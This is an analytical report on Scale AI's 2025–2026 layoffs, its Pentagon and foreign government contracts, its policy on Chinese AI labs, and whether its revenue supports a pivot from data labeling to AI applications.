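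## What did Scale cut, and how far has it moved to government and defense work?

Scale laid off about 200 employees in July 2025 and dozens more in December 2026, mainly in the business that supplies data to AI labs. Since the Meta deal, it has signed two defense agreements that could together be worth about $600 million, but the commitments disclosed so far total less than a tenth of that. Scale has worked for the military since 2020. Its applications work for governments and companies is growing, but the data business probably still brings in more money.

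### The layoffs

On 16 July 2025, about a month after the deal, Scale laid off roughly 200 of its 1,400 full-time employees (14%) and stopped working with 500 contractors. Droege also merged 16 generative AI teams into five, covering code, languages, experts, experimental projects and audio, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment* (2025).

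Droege told staff in a memo that Scale had "ramped up our GenAI capacity too quickly" and created "too many layers" and "excessive bureaucracy". He also cited "shifts in market demand", according to OODA Loop's summary of a Bloomberg report. These reasons are hard to separate, because a staff that suited Scale when it had Google's orders was too big without them. Scale may well have hired too fast, but the loss of customers probably explains why the cuts came when they did.

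In a statement to CRN for *Scale AI Layoffs Hit 14 Percent Of Staff After Meta’s $14.8B Investment*, Scale said it was "streamlining our data business" and would hire for its enterprise and government work, where it planned to add hundreds of people in the second half of 2025. In a review of the year, Scale AI (2026) said it had hired more than 500 people in 2025, but its total staff grew much less. The July layoffs left about 1,200 full-time employees, and in May 2026 Axios put the number at a little over 1,300. Many of the 500 must have joined before the layoffs or replaced people who left.

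Later in 2025, Scale closed a Dallas team of just over a dozen contractors who did general tasks, such as improving how chatbots write, according to TelecomLive's *ScaleAl, in which Mark Zuckerberg invested $14.3 billion, lays off entire team*. A Scale spokesperson called the team a "small experimental onsite program" and said the industry was moving toward "higher skill, expert data work", quoted in jitendra.co's *Scale AI Layoff*. The cut was small, but the explanation matches OpenAI's complaint that Scale lacked expertise.

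On 3 December 2026 Business Insider reported that Scale had cut jobs on its frontier data team, which serves the AI labs. Scale confirmed the cuts without giving a number, but Faisal writes that an unnamed person put them at "dozens". If that means about 50 people, Scale cut around 4% of its staff, but a much larger share of the team. Joe Osborne, a Scale spokesperson, said the company was "continuing to invest in our frontier data business" and was restructuring the team to suit what customers now need.

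Both parts of Osborne's statement could be true, for example if Scale is replacing generalists with specialists. But the shock of the Meta deal is a less convincing explanation for layoffs 18 months later than for the first round. Faisal suggests that the largest labs are doing more of their data work in-house and asking suppliers for more specialized evaluation. If he is right, Scale's data business would still have a problem even if every lab stopped worrying about Meta.

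### Defense work before the Meta deal

The headline figure for a government contract is usually a ceiling, the most the government may spend. The amount it has legally committed, called the obligation, can be far smaller.

In September 2020 the Army awarded Scale a $90.9 million contract to develop annotated datasets for military AI. Scale was the only bidder, and the Army obligated $16.5 million at signing, according to the official notice reproduced by HigherGov, a database of government contracts. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Defense Department's AI office, later signed a purchase agreement worth up to $249 million, GovConWire reported. Such an agreement sets the terms for future orders but doesn't guarantee any.

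Three months before the Meta deal, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a prototype meant to speed up planning for large operations. Planners need to know where units are, how ready they are, which bridges can carry their vehicles and how much ammunition is in stock. Much of this information sits in old, incompatible computer systems, so officers can spend hundreds of hours collecting it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025).

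Thunderforge combines language models with Lattice, a data-sharing system from the defense company Anduril. Microsoft is also a partner. The tools are supposed to help draft plans and test alternatives in simulated war games. The Defense Innovation Unit said they would also help with "theater-wide resource allocation", or deciding where forces and supplies should go across a region, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025). The US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to use the tools first. Neither the unit nor Scale disclosed the contract's value.

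Scale said the tools would be "always under human oversight". The protection this gives depends on what the officers check, because a draft plan that gets one bridge's capacity wrong can read as well as a correct one.

### The agreements since the deal

In August 2025 the Army awarded Scale a five-year research contract with a ceiling of $99.5 million, this time after 11 bids. Scale AI (2025) listed data labeling, software and engineering support among the work it would do. HigherGov's record of the contract, last modified that September, shows obligations of $2.3 million, about 2% of the ceiling. That was very early in the contract, so the low figure doesn't mean the Army lost interest. But the contract isn't strong evidence of expansion either, because its ceiling is only slightly above the value of the 2020 contract, which came from the same Army contracting command and was due to end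 in June 2024.

A second agreement, signed in September 2025, has grown much more. The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) agreed to spend up to $100 million with Scale over five years. The first project was a $40.7 million commitment for "AI-ready data", according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025). Harris (2025), writing for Scale in *From Prototype to Production*, said the agreement followed two and a half years of prototype work for the same office.

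In May 2026 the CDAO raised the ceiling to $500 million. Army, Navy and Marine Corps offices were already using the agreement, according to Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*. They can buy three main products:

- Data Engine is a system for preparing data and building computer vision models, which interpret images. Scale's workers in St. Louis label infrared and radar images for it, including images for software that helps soldiers recognize targets.
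- GenAI Platform lets government staff adapt and test generative AI models on classified networks, using their own data.
- Donovan helps analysts and commanders search and make sense of large collections of documents.

| Agreement | Date | Most it could be worth | Disclosed commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army annotated datasets | September 2020 | $90.9 million | $16.5 million at signing |
| Joint AI Center purchase agreement | Before the Meta deal | $249 million | None announced |
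| Thunderforge | March 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Army research | August 2025 | $99.5 million | $2.3 million |
| CDAO agreement | September 2025, raised May 2026 | $500 million | $40.7 million for the first project |

Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) called the new total a $500 million contract, but Harris described it as the "total potential value". Dan Tadross, who runs Scale's public sector business, told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the original agreement. If he meant that orders had come close to $100 million in less than eight months, that would be fast growth, but neither he nor Harris gave a figure for orders.

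The agreement is also easy to expand, because any part of the department can order from Scale at prices already negotiated, without holding a new competition, and the CDAO pays some of the cost. Wide use is therefore good evidence that military offices want what Scale sells, but weaker evidence that they compared Scale with other companies and preferred it.

Even if the government spends every dollar allowed under the two agreements since the deal, the average over five years would be modest for a company with revenue of almost $1 billion:

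($500 million + $99.5 million) ÷ 5 ≈ $120 million a year

That is about 12% of Scale's 2025 revenue. Thunderforge and any undisclosed contracts would raise that share, but the public record doesn't support calling Scale mainly a defense company.

Much of Scale's defense work is still data labeling. The largest commitment disclosed under the CDAO agreement is for preparing data, and Scale's workers in St. Louis label images much as its early workers did for self-driving cars. But Scale discussed its defense work under applications, not data, in its review of 2025. If its accounts classify the work the same way, some of the growth in "applications" comes from selling Scale's original service to a different customer.

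### Foreign governments and companies

Scale also works for governments abroad, and said in January 2026 that the Middle East was its fastest-growing region. In Qatar, it has helped deploy AI applications for the education ministry, the Council of Ministers and the national museums. It expected its international business to double in 2026, but published no starting figure.

This work is less like data labeling. *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, a November 2026 post by Mohamed for Scale, gives two examples of systems a government might want, one that checks permit applications against national regulations and one that drafts briefings for its cabinet. Scale first agrees with the agency on what a good answer looks like and builds a set of test cases. It then takes an existing model and, usually without retraining it, improves the model's instructions, the documents it can consult and the software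 around it until the results are good enough.

Mohamed writes that refining the instructions typically raises a system's score on such a test from around 70% to the high 80s or low 90s. A system that scores 90% still fails about one case in ten, which is a lot for permit applications. He says people make the final decision on permits and benefits. He also claims "dozens of production deployments across sectors and countries", but doesn't name the agencies or report how any of the systems performed in use.

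Scale named the Mayo Clinic, BP and the insurer Allianz as new commercial customers in its January review. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) adds the accounting firm EY, and Faisal adds the law firm Simpson Thacher. Without contract values, it's impossible to tell whether these deals are for company-wide systems or small trials.

### The policy on Chinese AI labs

In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, written for Scale on 5 December, Fenkell (2026) said the company has a "long-standing policy" of not training models for Chinese labs or selling them data, and that it had turned down revenue as a result. The month before, two US House committees had recommended that Congress examine such sales, and Fenkell welcomed the scrutiny.

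Fenkell's statement is clear about what Scale refuses to do, but it would be more persuasive if it gave the amount Scale turned down, the date it adopted the policy, and whether the policy covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies or sales through a middleman. Scale also has a commercial reason to publicize the policy. Fenkell was at a defense conference that weekend, meeting the officials Scale sells to, and he argued that other data suppliers should meet the same standard. If Scale makes no such sales, a rule against them could cost its competitors a good deal of revenue without costing Scale any.

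Fenkell argues that training data carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it" and shows where American AI is heading. The argument is reasonable, and Meta's rivals worried about using Scale for nearly the same reason after Meta bought its stake.

### How fast has revenue grown?

Several claims about Scale's growth in 2025 cite figures of about $1 billion, but they measure different things. Scale told Forbes that its revenue for the year was just under $1 billion. Heath reported a billion-dollar annual run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. Scale's January review claimed "over $1B in new business", which most likely means bookings, the value of contracts signed. Bookings can rise well before revenue does, because a company can sign a contract in December and earn the money over the next three years.

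Using $1 billion as a round figure for 2025 revenue, growth from 2024 was about 15%:

$1 billion ÷ $870 million ≈ 1.15

That is a respectable result for a company that reportedly lost most of its largest customer's business in the middle of the year. Scale wrote that its applications business had grown by "more than doubling revenue in the second half of the year", though the company's total revenue came nowhere near doubling. Scale didn't specify whether it was comparing those six months with the first half of 2025 or the second half of 2024.

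Droege said in September 2025 that applications brought in $200 million to $300 million. If he meant the whole year, and the second half brought in twice as much as the first, the $250 million midpoint would split into about $83 million in the first half and $167 million in the second.

Scale also reported "strong year-over-year growth" in its data business, which it said did best in the second half and had become profitable. Strong growth in both businesses is hard to reconcile with total revenue, which rose by at most about $130 million. If applications doubled over the full year to $250 million, they would account for $125 million of that increase, leaving the data business almost flat. Perhaps applications grew quickly only late in the year, or the $870 million revenue figure for 2024, which came from unnamed sources, was too high. Scale could settle this by publishing annual revenue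 for each business.

### Is it a pivot?

Dina and Axios both interpreted deSouza's hiring in July 2026 as a turn toward enterprise AI. But Axios also concluded from deSouza's comments that he saw applications as adding to the data business rather than replacing it.

Two months earlier, Droege (2026) had argued in *Ten Years of Scale* that Scale "was never just about labeling data", citing its 2020 decision to work with the Pentagon. That example only weakly supports his claim, because the Army's contract that year was for annotated datasets, a service Scale already sold to other kinds of customers.

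Scale also said in July 2026 that applications were on track to overtake data within 18 months, or by about the end of January 2028. Assuming it meant revenue, the forecast is plausible but ambitious. If applications brought in $250 million in 2025 and doubled in 2026, as Scale expected, they would reach $500 million. If the data business stayed at its 2025 level of roughly $750 million, applications would need to grow another 50% in 2027 to catch up. If data grew 15% a year, it would reach about $990 million in 2027, and applications would have to double again.

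Applications would also overtake data sooner if the data business shrank, so meeting the forecast wouldn't prove that Scale's new direction had worked. The December layoffs make such a decline more plausible, though Scale has found some new buyers for its data. Scale said it added ten robotics customers in 2025 and delivered more than 150,000 hours of data for robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

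Scale's pivot to applications shows more in where it puts its people and money than in its income. On the latest available figures, data still brought in about three times as much as applications. DeSouza also has a reason to keep the data business healthy, because Scale plans to move technical methods from it into applications faster. If Scale loses the labs' hardest projects, it will have fewer new methods to move.
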